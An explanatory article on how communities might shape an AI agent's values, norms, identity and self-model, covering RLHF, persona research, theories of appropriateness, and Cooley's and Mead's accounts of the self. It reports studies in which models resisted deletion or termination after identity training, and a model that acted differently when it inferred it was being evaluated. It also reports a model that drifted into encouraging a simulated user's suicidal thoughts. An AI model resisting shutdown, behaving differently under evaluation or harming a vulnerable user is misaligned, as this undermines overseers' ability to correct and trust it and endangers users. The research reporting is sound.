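# How a Community Shapes an Artificial Agent's Values, Identity and Self-Model

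## What it means for a community to shape an agent

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of writing. Developers usually decide in advance how such an agent should behave, write rules for it, and train it to follow them. Some researchers propose that the agent should also learn its values, and its understanding of what it is, from the people or agents around it, much as a child does. This proposal falls under the wider problem of value alignment, which *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides into a technical part (how to get an agent to act on certain values) and a normative part (which values those should be).

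Suppose a company places an AI assistant in an online forum where amateur programmers post their code for criticism. The members like bluntness. A reply that opens with "this will crash on an empty file" gets upvotes, while a reply that first thanks the poster for sharing gets none, or gets a sarcastic answer. After some months, the assistant's replies are as curt as everyone else's. Saying that the forum has shaped the assistant could describe several quite different events.

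### The basic terms

The forum is a community, meaning a set of people or agents who interact repeatedly and respond to one another's conduct. Its members expect criticism to come first and without padding. This shared expectation is a norm because they enforce it with approval and disapproval. The upvotes and the sarcasm are sanctions, responses that encourage or discourage a behaviour. A value is broader than a norm. It is a standing priority, such as honesty or the welfare of the person asking, that guides an agent's choices across situations. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers and found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It puts values at the most abstract level and treats norms as one way people make a value concrete in a particular setting.

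Norms and values can therefore change separately. The assistant may have prioritized the poster's progress from the start and now pursue it in the forum's manner, in which case it follows a new norm but keeps its old value. A change in values alone is harder to spot. An assistant that was already curt might come to put votes ahead of accuracy, and criticize whichever fault the crowd most enjoys seeing criticized, without changing its tone.

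A persona is the character that developers or users train or instruct a language model to present. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, and adds that a person who writes formally at work and casually with friends still has a single persona. By that definition, an assistant that is blunt in the forum and gentle with a nervous student elsewhere may still have one persona. An agent's identity is the set of traits, roles and group memberships that others present it as having and that guide how it acts. If the moderators give the assistant a member's badge and it starts to write "we" about the regulars, its identity has changed, though it may criticise code just as before. An agent's self-model is the information it holds about itself and uses to describe or predict its own behaviour, which does not imply that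 it is conscious. A self-model can be wrong, for example when an assistant is rude to everyone on the forum but describes itself as warm and patient when a user asks.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a separation of this kind. When instructed to act as a lawyer or a debugger, language models typically took on the role but still called themselves an AI.

### How developers make a language model

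In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a document. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to improve these predictions. The documents include books, news, code and conversations on web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model can only continue a forum thread well if it simulates the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions.

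A model that has been through only this stage does little but continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a plant-breeding treaty. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the second stage of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

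That second stage, post-training, combines several methods. Developers show the model example answers to teach it the question-and-answer format, train it on tasks whose answers a program can check, and train it on human preferences. According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A forum's taste for bluntness is one such quality.

The usual method for preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In one of Lambert's illustrations a user is panicking about a presentation the next day; one answer tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and the other acknowledges the stress before it suggests a quick practice run. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.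 The standard formula dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among the judges. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities match the choices people made. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step doesn't require the human judges, because the reward model takes their place.

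A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's preferences. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's *RLHF Book* notes that one number has to compress helpfulness, honesty and much else. If the forum's members preferred the blunt answers because those were also the correct ones, a reward model fitted to their choices could still reward bluntness.

### Five routes from a community to an agent

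A community can shape an agent through its weights, its context (the text available to the model when it writes a reply), or the standing instructions that an operator places at the start of every conversation.

Pretraining text changes a model's weights. If a developer's training collection includes the forum's archive, the model becomes better at predicting the regulars' posts and so at writing like them. The change persists in the weights, though later training can weaken or hide it. It does not by itself make the assistant blunt. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies a large cast of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, though they say they are unsure how complete this account is. What an archive contains about the assistant itself may matter more directly. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and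 colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. Threads complaining that the forum's bot is rude could conceivably have a similar effect on a later model.

Feedback in post-training also changes the weights. A developer turns the forum's votes into pairs of better and worse replies, fits a reward model to them and uses it to train the assistant. The effect persists after the voting stops, and it may carry over to settings outside the forum where nobody asked for bluntness. Much preference data comes from a less communal source. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes labelers who compare outputs under detailed instructions from the developer. If they work separately, without reacting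 to one another, they are not a community in the sense used above.

An agent can also learn without anyone judging its replies, by watching what members do, inferring what they want and acting on that inference. One formal version is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Gabriel stresses that many different reward functions fit the same conduct. The regulars may be curt because they prize honesty, because they are short of time, or because they enjoy humiliating beginners, and all three motives usually produce the same posts. Training the assistant on a record of the forum stores what it learns in its weights, whereas an assistant that only reads the latest threads before it replies retains what it learns only while those threads are in its context.

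Conversation doesn't change a model's weights. If the context fills with blunt exchanges, the model replies bluntly too, but the influence ends with the conversation. Some assistants also keep a stored memory of notes, such as "the regulars dislike preamble", that they load into later sessions. The influence then lasts as long as the software keeps loading the notes.

Lu and colleagues measured the internal activity of three models along a direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. This case shows that conversation can greatly change a model's conduct without changing its weights,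 though it involved a single simulated user rather than a community. The findings also suggest that an assistant would stay fairly close to its default in a forum about code, unless members asked it about its own workings.

The fifth route is written principles drawn from public consultation. An organiser asks people what rules the agent should follow and condenses the replies into a text. The developer can put that text into the standing instructions, where it applies until someone edits it, or train the model on it. One training method is Constitutional AI, which compares a model's answers with written principles and uses the comparisons to guide training, so the principles affect the weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this method to give three models 11 example personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, and report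 that it shaped the persona more effectively than instructions did. Consultation may also yield a different norm from the one that votes would teach, because the forum's members could endorse courtesy in a poll and still upvote insults.

### Imitation, internalization and a changed self-model

The weakest claim about the curt assistant is that it imitates the forum's manner while the forum, or an instruction to sound like it, is present. To support this claim, its replies need only become blunter after exposure to the forum, and be blunter than those of an identical assistant that the company placed elsewhere. Gentle replies in other settings would not count against the claim. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates the persona a model expresses from the instruction that elicits it, and notes that a character that hardly shows under the default instructions may appear strongly on request.

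Internalization means that a socially learned behaviour continues when the community no longer rewards or watches it. An experimenter would test for it by removing the votes, the stored notes, the instructions and everything in the prompt that resembles the forum, then checking whether the assistant is still blunt. If it is, and if interaction with the forum caused the bluntness, the assistant has undergone socialization, a lasting change in conduct caused by interaction with a community. A change in the weights is not enough to establish this, since the weights may encode a habit of being blunt only when the text looks like a code forum.

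The part about watching is difficult to test. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. An assistant that stays blunt in a laboratory may likewise be responding to signs that it is being tested, so the experimenter has to vary what the assistant can infer about its audience.

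A claim that the assistant's self-model has changed needs evidence of how it describes itself as well as how it behaves. It would be promising evidence if developers trained the assistant only on blunt replies, never on statements about itself, and it then described itself as blunt. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that models can describe trained behaviours in this way, and that a very small addition to the weights is enough to produce the effect.

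Such descriptions need a control because they may come from general knowledge about AI assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them instead about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. If the forum's assistant calls itself blunt, the experimenter should also ask it how AI assistants in general behave, and check whether its answer about itself fits its conduct better than the general answer does.

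The other way to test a self-model is to change it and see whether conduct changes. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues in which the word "I" was said to refer to the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They filtered out every statement of a preference, intention or value judgement from the dialogues. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the same models without this training, and those trained to identify with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. Resistance to changes in other attributes mostly fell. The choices were answers to written scenarios, and the researchers, not a community, supplied the self-descriptions. Still, this is fairly direct evidence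 that information a model holds about itself can alter what it chooses. It is compatible with the poor forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar found, since a self-model can affect conduct without predicting it well.

Formal models can show how socialization would proceed under stated assumptions, but not whether real agents meet those assumptions. Experiments with human groups and training experiments on language models can isolate a community's effects and test whether they last. Simulated societies let researchers watch norms form among agents. Studies of deployed systems include real users but give researchers much less control. Surveys measure cultural alignment, which is how well a model's answers or conduct fit the values and norms of a given culture, but they do not show how that fit arose. Records of public feedback can show whose judgements the developers collected.

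## Arguments for and against learning values from a community

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested building a child-like program and educating it instead of trying to program an adult mind directly. *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts that he named three contributors to an adult mind: its initial state, its education and its other experience. He expected rewards and punishments to be only part of the education, and thought the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine.

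### The argument from upbringing

Cultures define morality differently and follow different norms. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), from a group led by the University of Washington computer scientist Rajesh Rao, argues that this makes a universal moral code for AI difficult or even impossible to construct. It argues that an agent should instead acquire the moral, ethical and cultural codes of the human community it operates in, as a child learns the values and norms of the culture they grow up in. The paper proposes inverse reinforcement learning as the method.

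Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Growing AI within a Culture* describes a plan for large numbers of people from different cultures to "raise" agents in online virtual worlds, where the agents would learn by observing and interacting with them. A grant of $233,999 supported the work from January 2020 to December 2022. The team argued that such a machine could learn a culture's rules, norms and values, but not that it would be a moral agent. In an experiment the team later published, agents used records of a cooking game to infer how generous two groups of people were, which is closer to watching a community than to growing up in one.

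Cultures differ, but they share some moral preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) cites a study that collected over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. People around the world generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. An agent given these shared preferences, with their strength adjusted to its community, would fit this pattern about as well as one that learned all its values from the community.

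The lack of an agreed moral code doesn't show that an agent should follow a local one, because a developer could instead limit the agent to the few rules that nearly everyone accepts, or ask people to vote. "Follow the norms of the community you serve" is also a universal rule, and a community that believes its morality binds all people would not accept it. In a University of Washington news release, Rao says that developers shouldn't hard-code a universal set of values because many cultures have their own. This is a good reason not to impose one culture's whole code on the others, but developers could still set some universal limits.

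The claim about children has some support. Earlier research at the same university found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more altruistic than those from other cultures. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist in Rao's group, says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". The toddler finding suggests that culture matters early, but it doesn't by itself show that the children learned by watching, since parents also praise, correct and explain.

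*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that young children, like chimpanzees, have a basic form of empathy on which social behaviour builds. When a child sees an adult comfort a crying sibling, the crying already upsets her, but an agent that fits a reward function to the same scene learns only that comforting tends to follow crying. This difference would matter most in a cruel household, where empathy gives a child some reason to resist what she sees, while the agent has only the behaviour it observed. Even so, *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) observes that a child with abusive parents may learn that it is right to behave as they do.

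A language model, however, starts with knowledge that no infant has. Leibo and colleagues recall a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. Researchers then thought this sort of common sense would be very hard to specify. A current language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone. Raising such a model in a community would therefore mostly mean selecting among norms it can already describe. It is still unclear whether the model would follow those norms for any reason besides the community's approval.

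Watching people also leaves gaps. Gabriel points out that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people face, so a learner can infer little from it about rare situations such as emergencies, which may be morally important. Learning from what people say has a different flaw, which Leibo and colleagues illustrate with a person who belongs to four groups. Two groups rank three options A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. B is an obvious compromise because it is every group's second choice. But people usually say "around here we do A" and hardly ever recite a full ranking, so the learner hears A twice and C twice, never hears of B, and ends up at one of the extremes.

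### A theory of appropriateness

The argument from upbringing needs an account of what an agent learns when it learns a community's norms. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer a detailed one. They argue that people disagree deeply but live together anyway because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the idea that people in a society share a hidden common goal that a sufficiently clever machine could discover.

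Their central definition is that a behaviour is normative when a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. English speakers answer the phone with "hello" because other people do, and another word would serve equally well. To make this exact, Leibo and colleagues imagine editing someone's memory. Let *o* be a situation, *a* the usual response, *m* the person's memory, and *m′* the same memory after an editor has replaced every record of *a* in that situation with a different response, *a′*. The person is sensitive to convention if

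P(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < P(*a* | *o*, *m*) and P(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < P(*a′* | *o*, *m′*)

Replacing a person's memories of one response with memories of another makes the old response less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. For example, if all your memories of "hello" became memories of "duck duck duck", you would answer the phone with "duck duck duck". In the full version of this thought experiment, the editor changes only a fraction of the relevant memories, and the new response becomes more likely as the fraction grows. People also copy things because they work, as carpenters copy a joint that holds. Copying the joint for that reason does not make it a convention, though other carpenters may well praise it and so make it normative.

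The definition of sanctioning uses the same device. When an expression of disapproval is inserted after a remembered action, a person who is sensitive to sanctions becomes less likely to perform that action. The disapproved action may be someone else's, so hearing about it through gossip is enough. Unlike the reward models used in training on human feedback, this definition does not require a numerical score, although Leibo and colleagues grant that their theory could be restated in terms of rewards.

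The way people express disapproval is itself a convention, so a newcomer can miss it. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit community and missed repeated warnings about displaying emotion in public, so her hosts had to make their disapproval steadily plainer. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms, but this depends on newcomers recognizing which actions are sanctions. Even Briggs, an adult and a trained observer, could not do so at first. An agent that mistook polite silence for assent would learn the wrong norm, even if the evidence it learned from was good.

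"Generically" refers to a convention's scope, the set of people who reproduce it. One author's family expected everyone to wash their hands on coming home, and the scope of that convention was one household. Disapproval of littering in parks extends across much of a society and applies to people who have never met. Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for conduct backed by sanctions of this wide scope. A taste for blunt criticism might count as a norm if thousands of strangers enforced it on a forum, but not if only five friends did. Both cases would count under the wider sense of "norm", which includes any expectation that a community enforces.

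Because of this difference in scope, friends can change what is appropriate between them through their own choices, for instance by taking turns to pay for dinner or by one betraying the other, but nobody can do this alone among strangers. If fifty people each independently play their part in a shared routine 99% of the time, the whole routine succeeds only about 61% of the time, because the individual probabilities multiply. One person can therefore easily disrupt a convention, but many people have to switch together to replace it.

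Norms may also be explicit or implicit. An explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, has a standard wording that the whole community shares. People consistently follow an implicit norm, such as how close to stand in conversation, without being able to agree on its wording. The two can conflict, as when a sign sets the speed limit at 65 miles per hour on a road where everyone expects drivers to do 75. Leibo and colleagues argue that the implicit norm usually prevails in private, while a law with a credible enforcer can prevail in public. After enough repetition, people may internalize the law, meaning that they obey it even when alone.

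They extend the distinction between explicit and implicit norms to language models. A rule in a model's standing instructions is an explicit norm, and anything a developer trains into the weights is an implicit one. Constitutional AI's norms are therefore implicit, even though its developers write their principles down, because training builds those principles into the weights.

Reactions to a single remark can illustrate the theory. Suppose Nadia describes how her father drove four hours to her graduation and arrived a day late, and her listener replies, "Your father is the worst." If the listener is Tom, a friend of twenty years with whom she has always traded insults, she laughs. If it is a colleague who started on Monday, everyone at the table goes quiet. Leibo and colleagues use a similar case: many people hold that you may criticize your own father but not somebody else's, so Nadia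 could have made the remark herself in either setting. At work, this widely shared pattern of disapproval determines how people react. Between Nadia and Tom, a much narrower convention overrides it, because they have learned over the years to hear each other's insults as affection.

If an AI assistant joins Nadia and Tom's group chat and learns from the log, it will tend to make the remark too, because the log contains the remark followed by laughter. That would probably be a mistake. Tom can say it because of his history with Nadia, while an assistant that joined last week is in the same position as the colleague. To behave well, the assistant has to learn who may say what to whom, and it can learn this from a record of words and reactions only if the record covers enough different speakers.

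Leibo and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for a single standard of appropriate behaviour. A model built to offend nobody tends to sound like a customer-service representative everywhere, including in a comedy-writing app. They prefer many models, each adjusted by its users. A follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), compares the usual alignment researcher to an astronomer seeking a clearer view of something true. It recommends working like a tailor instead, stitching together people who will go on disagreeing.

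### Conformity and moral error

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate conduct can be wrong. Slavery was appropriate in the societies that practised it. They also cite a less dramatic finding by Babcock and colleagues, that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, are asked to do them, and agree to do them more often than men. An agent that learned to assign work from an office's history might ask a woman to take the minutes. If she agrees and nobody objects, the agent has behaved appropriately, judged by the sanctions it can observe.

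Gabriel objects that facts about what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because people may be mistaken, so an agent cannot become ethical just by learning from existing choices. Some of these mistakes are hard to detect from behaviour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have had little all their lives may come to want little. An agent that learned from their requests would keep giving them little. Other people have preferences about how their neighbours should live, or want someone else to fail.

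One could answer that there is no neutral standpoint from which to call a whole community mistaken. Leibo and colleagues lean towards this view, though they take no position on whether a few norms, such as limiting harm, hold for every society. But they also write that calling something moral means asserting that the community approves of it. On that account, the first person in a slaveholding society to call slavery immoral said something false. A more charitable reading is that she was trying to start a new pattern of disapproval, but this doesn't explain how she could have been right while almost everyone around her was wrong.

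A conformist agent would treat such a reformer badly. It would have only a handful of examples of people acting as she does and thousands of people acting otherwise, and reports of others rebuking her would make it still less likely to follow her example. It may then rebuke her too. Leibo and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect in which each sanction is further evidence that the conduct deserves sanctioning. One widely used agent could add far more to this effect than one person could. The effect would be worst where many people privately dislike a norm but stay silent because they expect disapproval. Such norms can collapse quickly once people notice how many others share their view, and an agent that kept repeating the apparent consensus would make that shared view harder to notice.

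Written rules are not clearly better here. A code written by respectable members of a slaveholding society would probably have protected slavery, and kept protecting it after opinion changed, until someone amended it. An agent would also have to decide which reformers deserve support. Many people who defy their community believe they are justified, and backing all of them would be no more reliable than backing none.

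The most promising reply is that communities also have practices for criticizing their own norms, and an agent could learn these too. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask what designers should do when a whole society is in moral error. They point to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued that certain institutions and social practices reduce the risk of systematic error. The theory of appropriateness is compatible with such practices. Legal systems contain rules for changing other rules. People discuss how a rule applies to a new case, and others learn from the discussion. An argument that someone invents to excuse a decision may spread and influence the later decisions of people who heard it.

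The office's staff handbook may promise a fair division of work. An agent that had learned this promise, and that colleagues may hold one another to it, could point out that women had taken the minutes at nine of the last ten meetings. The agent would then be siding with a reformer on grounds the community already accepts, as many actual reformers have argued their own cases.

This reply has limits, because the theory treats standards for good criticism as norms too. A community that accepts only appeals to scripture would teach the agent to accept nothing else, and one that punishes all criticism would teach it to stay quiet. Also, if implicit norms usually prevail over explicit ones in private, an agent that learns by imitating conduct will pick up implicit norms, such as who takes the minutes, and treat the handbook as something to quote rather than follow. To prevent this, the developer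 would have to give extra weight to the community's stated principles and its arguments about them, and that choice doesn't come from observing the community.

### Whose community

Gabriel argues that learning from examples only moves the moral question elsewhere, because someone still has to decide which people the agent learns from, which data represent them, and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical. Rao's group made such a choice when it sorted the players of its cooking game by ethnicity. The agents might have learned something different if the group had sorted the players by religion, age or income.

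Even members of a well-defined community may have conflicting values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a city deciding how to use its land. Planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents want different things from the same plot, and an agent that works for the city serves all of them. Tzeng and Dignum argue that combining their values is a problem of moral and social choice that optimization cannot solve. They propose that agents model each party's values and help the parties negotiate. The agents would also have to keep learning, because values change, for instance when people become more concerned about the environment.

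Gabriel sees merit in aligning an agent with a community's moral beliefs. Shared ideals help people cooperate, and an agent that respected them would be less likely to assist someone's malicious aims. He prefers these beliefs as a target over bare instructions, which an agent may take too literally, and over revealed preferences, which include the harmful wants described above. But he gives three reasons why local principles are not enough. First, some societies widely support oppressive practices. Second, groups with decent principles still come into conflict because their principles differ. Third, AI may be hard to divide by territory, as the internet has been.

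He therefore asks how to choose principles fairly, rather than which moral theory is true. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, and even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Building that theory into powerful machines would mean dominating the people who don't accept it. People might agree on a fair method, though, and he considers several.

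One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The consensus is stronger on what nobody may do to a person than on what people are owed, so it can guide an agent on what to avoid but not on what to aim for. A review of 84 published documents on AI ethics also found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but the documents interpreted these principles in substantially different ways.

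Gabriel also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want to keep opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Another approach adds up people's actual views, by voting or some other rule. Results in social choice theory, beginning with Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, limit what this can achieve, because every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some condition that seems very mild. It is also difficult in practice to reach the people such a procedure is supposed to represent.

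Leibo and colleagues would avoid much of this by letting communities run their own models. A company would supply a base model, and each forum, app or workplace would adapt a copy and keep correcting it. People who disliked the norms of one community's model could move to another. They acknowledge problems with this arrangement. Correcting a shared model takes effort and benefits everyone, so members may leave the work to others. People with close ties to a community can't easily leave it. An extremist network could instruct its copy to deny the Holocaust.

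Leibo and colleagues say that whether the company should prevent that depends on the circumstances and the law. So for most communities, the choice of whose norms to follow passes to the members, but someone outside still decides which communities may adapt the model and how far.

### Written principles and hybrids

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of classifying methods for teaching values to machines. Bottom-up methods learn from many human judgements. Delphi, for example, was trained on 1.7 million annotations about everyday conduct. Top-down methods encode explicit rules or principles, and often work poorly in complicated situations. Hybrid methods adjust learned norms and guiding principles to fit each other.

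The main advantage of written principles is that people can read them. An outsider can object to a sentence, and a developer can change it for a stated reason. Nobody can do this with a tendency that a model absorbed from many conversations. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* makes the related point that it is hard to certify that a learned system meets any given requirement.

Written principles lack detail. Leibo and colleagues write of the "poverty of proverbs", meaning that a saying short enough to remember holds too little information to settle hard cases. Laws can be longer, but even a long text is hard to apply to a case like the remark about Nadia's father. "Don't insult users" is a clear rule only to someone who already knows what counts as an insult between these two people, and that knowledge comes from the community. Leibo and colleagues therefore expect explicit rules to work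 best for banning broad categories of speech, and learned norms for making finer distinctions.

This suggests letting an agent learn within fixed limits, as several authors propose. In *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, developers choose moral exemplars for the agent to learn from, then keep only the exemplars' actions that comply with rules fixed in advance. Choosing the exemplars addresses the worry about abusive parents, and the rules guard against an exemplar behaving badly. Leibo and colleagues place the limits in the base model, whose provider would be responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards while communities adjust the rest. They add that a model may learn a new norm some time before it acts on it, which leaves time for tests. *Formal Raising* starts from "model raising", a developmental approach by Aydin and colleagues. Because it is difficult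 to certify what a system has learned, the paper proposes that ethical properties developers can verify be built into the system's development.

A hybrid uses agreed principles only as limits, so it needs fewer of them than a complete moral code does. The question of whose values to use then applies only to the limits, and a consensus on human rights may be enough to settle it. Researchers can use formal models to examine whether built-in prohibitions hold up better than learned rules. Deciding how much the limits should cover is harder. A ban on violence would not stop the office agent from assigning minute-taking to women. A rule specific enough to stop it would have to list the unrewarding tasks, and the people who have been doing those tasks know best which ones they are.

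## Theories of how a self-model forms through others

An agent could learn every norm of a community and still have no information about itself. Early in the twentieth century, two American social theorists argued that people get this information from one another. Their accounts are about humans but are specific enough to compare with what a machine does.

### Cooley's looking-glass self

The sociologist Cooley (1902), in *The Looking-Glass Self*, held that a person's idea of himself often has three parts: how he imagines he appears to someone else, how he imagines that person judges his appearance, and a feeling in response, such as pride or mortification. Cooley thought the imagined judgement was essential and warned that the comparison with a mirror hardly suggests it. What a man feels therefore depends on whose judgement he imagines. He may boast to one acquaintance about a sharp business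 deal that he would be ashamed to admit to another.

To learn about itself in this way, the forum's assistant would have to represent how its post looks to a particular regular and what that regular thinks of such posts, and then act differently as a result. It could easily get the regular's opinion wrong, since it only imagines the judgement. An assistant that just produces more of whatever got upvotes doesn't represent anyone's opinion of it. Cooley's account also ends in a feeling, which a machine version has to replace with something measurable, such as a lower chance of posting the same thing again. This leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

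### Mead and the attitude of the group

In *Mind, Self, and Society*, the philosopher George Herbert Mead (1934) argued that an individual becomes an object to himself by taking the attitudes of other people towards him. For example, someone starts to say something unpleasant, realizes that it is cruel, and stops, because his own words have produced in him the response they would have produced in the listener. Mead knew of no behaviour except language in which this happens.

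Mead described two stages, illustrating them with children's play and organised games. In play, a child is a parent for a while and then a teacher, and neither role constrains the next. In baseball, a player who throws the ball must also anticipate how the others will respond, including whoever will catch it. Mead called this organised set of attitudes the "generalized other". At first, a child's self consists of particular people's attitudes towards him. It develops fully when he can take the attitude of the whole group. A man who says "this is my property" appeals to an attitude that everyone in his community shares, including respect for other people's property. A dog will fight another dog to keep a bone, but it doesn't take the other dog's attitude.

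Mead also separated the self from habits. People have habits of intonation that others hear but they do not, and he did not count these as part of the conscious self. The assistant's curtness could be a similar habit, picked up from the regulars. To have a self in Mead's sense, the assistant would have to read its own draft as the forum would and revise it before anyone replied.

A language model does part of this automatically, because each word it writes enters its context and affects the words that follow. In an online comment, Dumas says he likes the idea that the assistant character also has some power over the system that produces it. He cites model-written stories in which a character writes in a magic book and those words then steer the rest of the story. But a model that responds to its own words does not necessarily respond as a group would. A researcher could test for this by having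 a model revise the same draft in front of different groups and checking whether the revisions follow each group's standards.

Mead thought that a self can arise only within social experience but can then survive without company. A person in lifelong solitary confinement can still think and converse with himself as he used to with others, which is close to internalization. Mead also thought it normal for a person to have several selves, one for each set of acquaintances. The wider community usually holds these selves together, but sometimes it fails to. Mead mentions a professor of education who disappeared and later turned up in a logging camp, having forgotten the rest of his life.

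In his 1930 essay *Cooley's Contribution to American Social Thought*, Mead praised Cooley for treating the self and other people as equally real, with neither coming first. But he objected that Cooley placed both in the imagination, and he looked instead to how people communicated and acted before they had an inner world to imagine things in. A researcher following Cooley would measure whether a system represents an observer's judgement, while one following Mead would also measure whether that judgement controls what the system does next. Mead added that Cooley's sociology was in a sense an account of the American community Cooley belonged to, so a general theory of the self can also contain one community's norms.

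### Computational Transcendence

Cooley noticed that a golfer whose ball lands in the rough will say "I am in the long grass". People extend "I" to things outside their bodies when they identify their purposes with them. Computational Transcendence, a framework that Deshmukh and Srinivasa published in 2022, gives a similar idea a numerical form. An agent has a set of things it identifies with, which may include other agents, groups or abstract values. Each thing *o* lies at some distance *d*(*o*) from the agent. A number γ between 0 and 1, the agent's transcendence level, determines how quickly things matter less as they get further away. The agent values a choice *c* at

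U(*c*) = Σ γ^*d*(*o*) · u(*c*, *o*) / Σ γ^*d*(*o*)

Here u(*c*, *o*) is the value of the choice to *o*, and the sums run over everything in the agent's identity. Suppose γ is 0.8, and an agent identifies with itself at distance 0 and with a colleague at distance 1, so their weights are 1 and 0.8. A choice that gains the agent 3 points and loses the colleague 5 has a value of (3 − 4)/1.8, or about −0.56, so the agent does better to reject it. If the colleague is at distance 4, her weight falls to 0.41, the value rises to about +0.68, and the agent accepts the choice.

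The formula is hard to apply to values because nobody can directly measure what a bus ride is worth in terms of a value like environmentalism. Sama, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *An Identity Based Agent Model for AI Value Alignment*, therefore add a table of weights that links each value to measurable quantities. In their simulation of commuters, the weights for frugalism are 60% for cost and 20% each for travel time and crowding. For idealism, they are 70% for carbon emissions and 10% for each of the other three. Crowding has the largest weight for individualism, while cost, time and crowding have equal weights for pragmatism.

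If an agent with γ = 0.8 has only two values in its identity, frugalism at distance 1 and idealism at distance 4, it gives cost 43% of the weight in its decisions and carbon 24%. If the two values swap distances, cost gets 27% and carbon 46%. The agent learns these distances. After every ten trips, it adds up how well its trips served each value, then moves a value closer if it did better than a set threshold and further away if it did worse. The researchers write the translation table by hand, so the agent learns how much it identifies with frugalism but not what frugalism is.

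The simulation had 500 agents in a random social network, choosing between a bus and a taxi for a journey across Bangalore. The bus cost 20 units and took 47 minutes on average, while the taxi cost 300 and took 20. A bus with 40 passengers emits 5 grams of carbon per passenger per kilometre, and a taxi with three emits about 13. With no pressure to conform, 66.5% of the agents settled on the taxi, even though idealism had become the most prominent value in the population. Sama and colleagues suggest that the taxi's other benefits made up for its emissions. Bus and taxi users differed only slightly in their closeness to idealism but a lot in their closeness to frugalism and individualism, so an agent that named idealism as its most important value could still choose the taxi.

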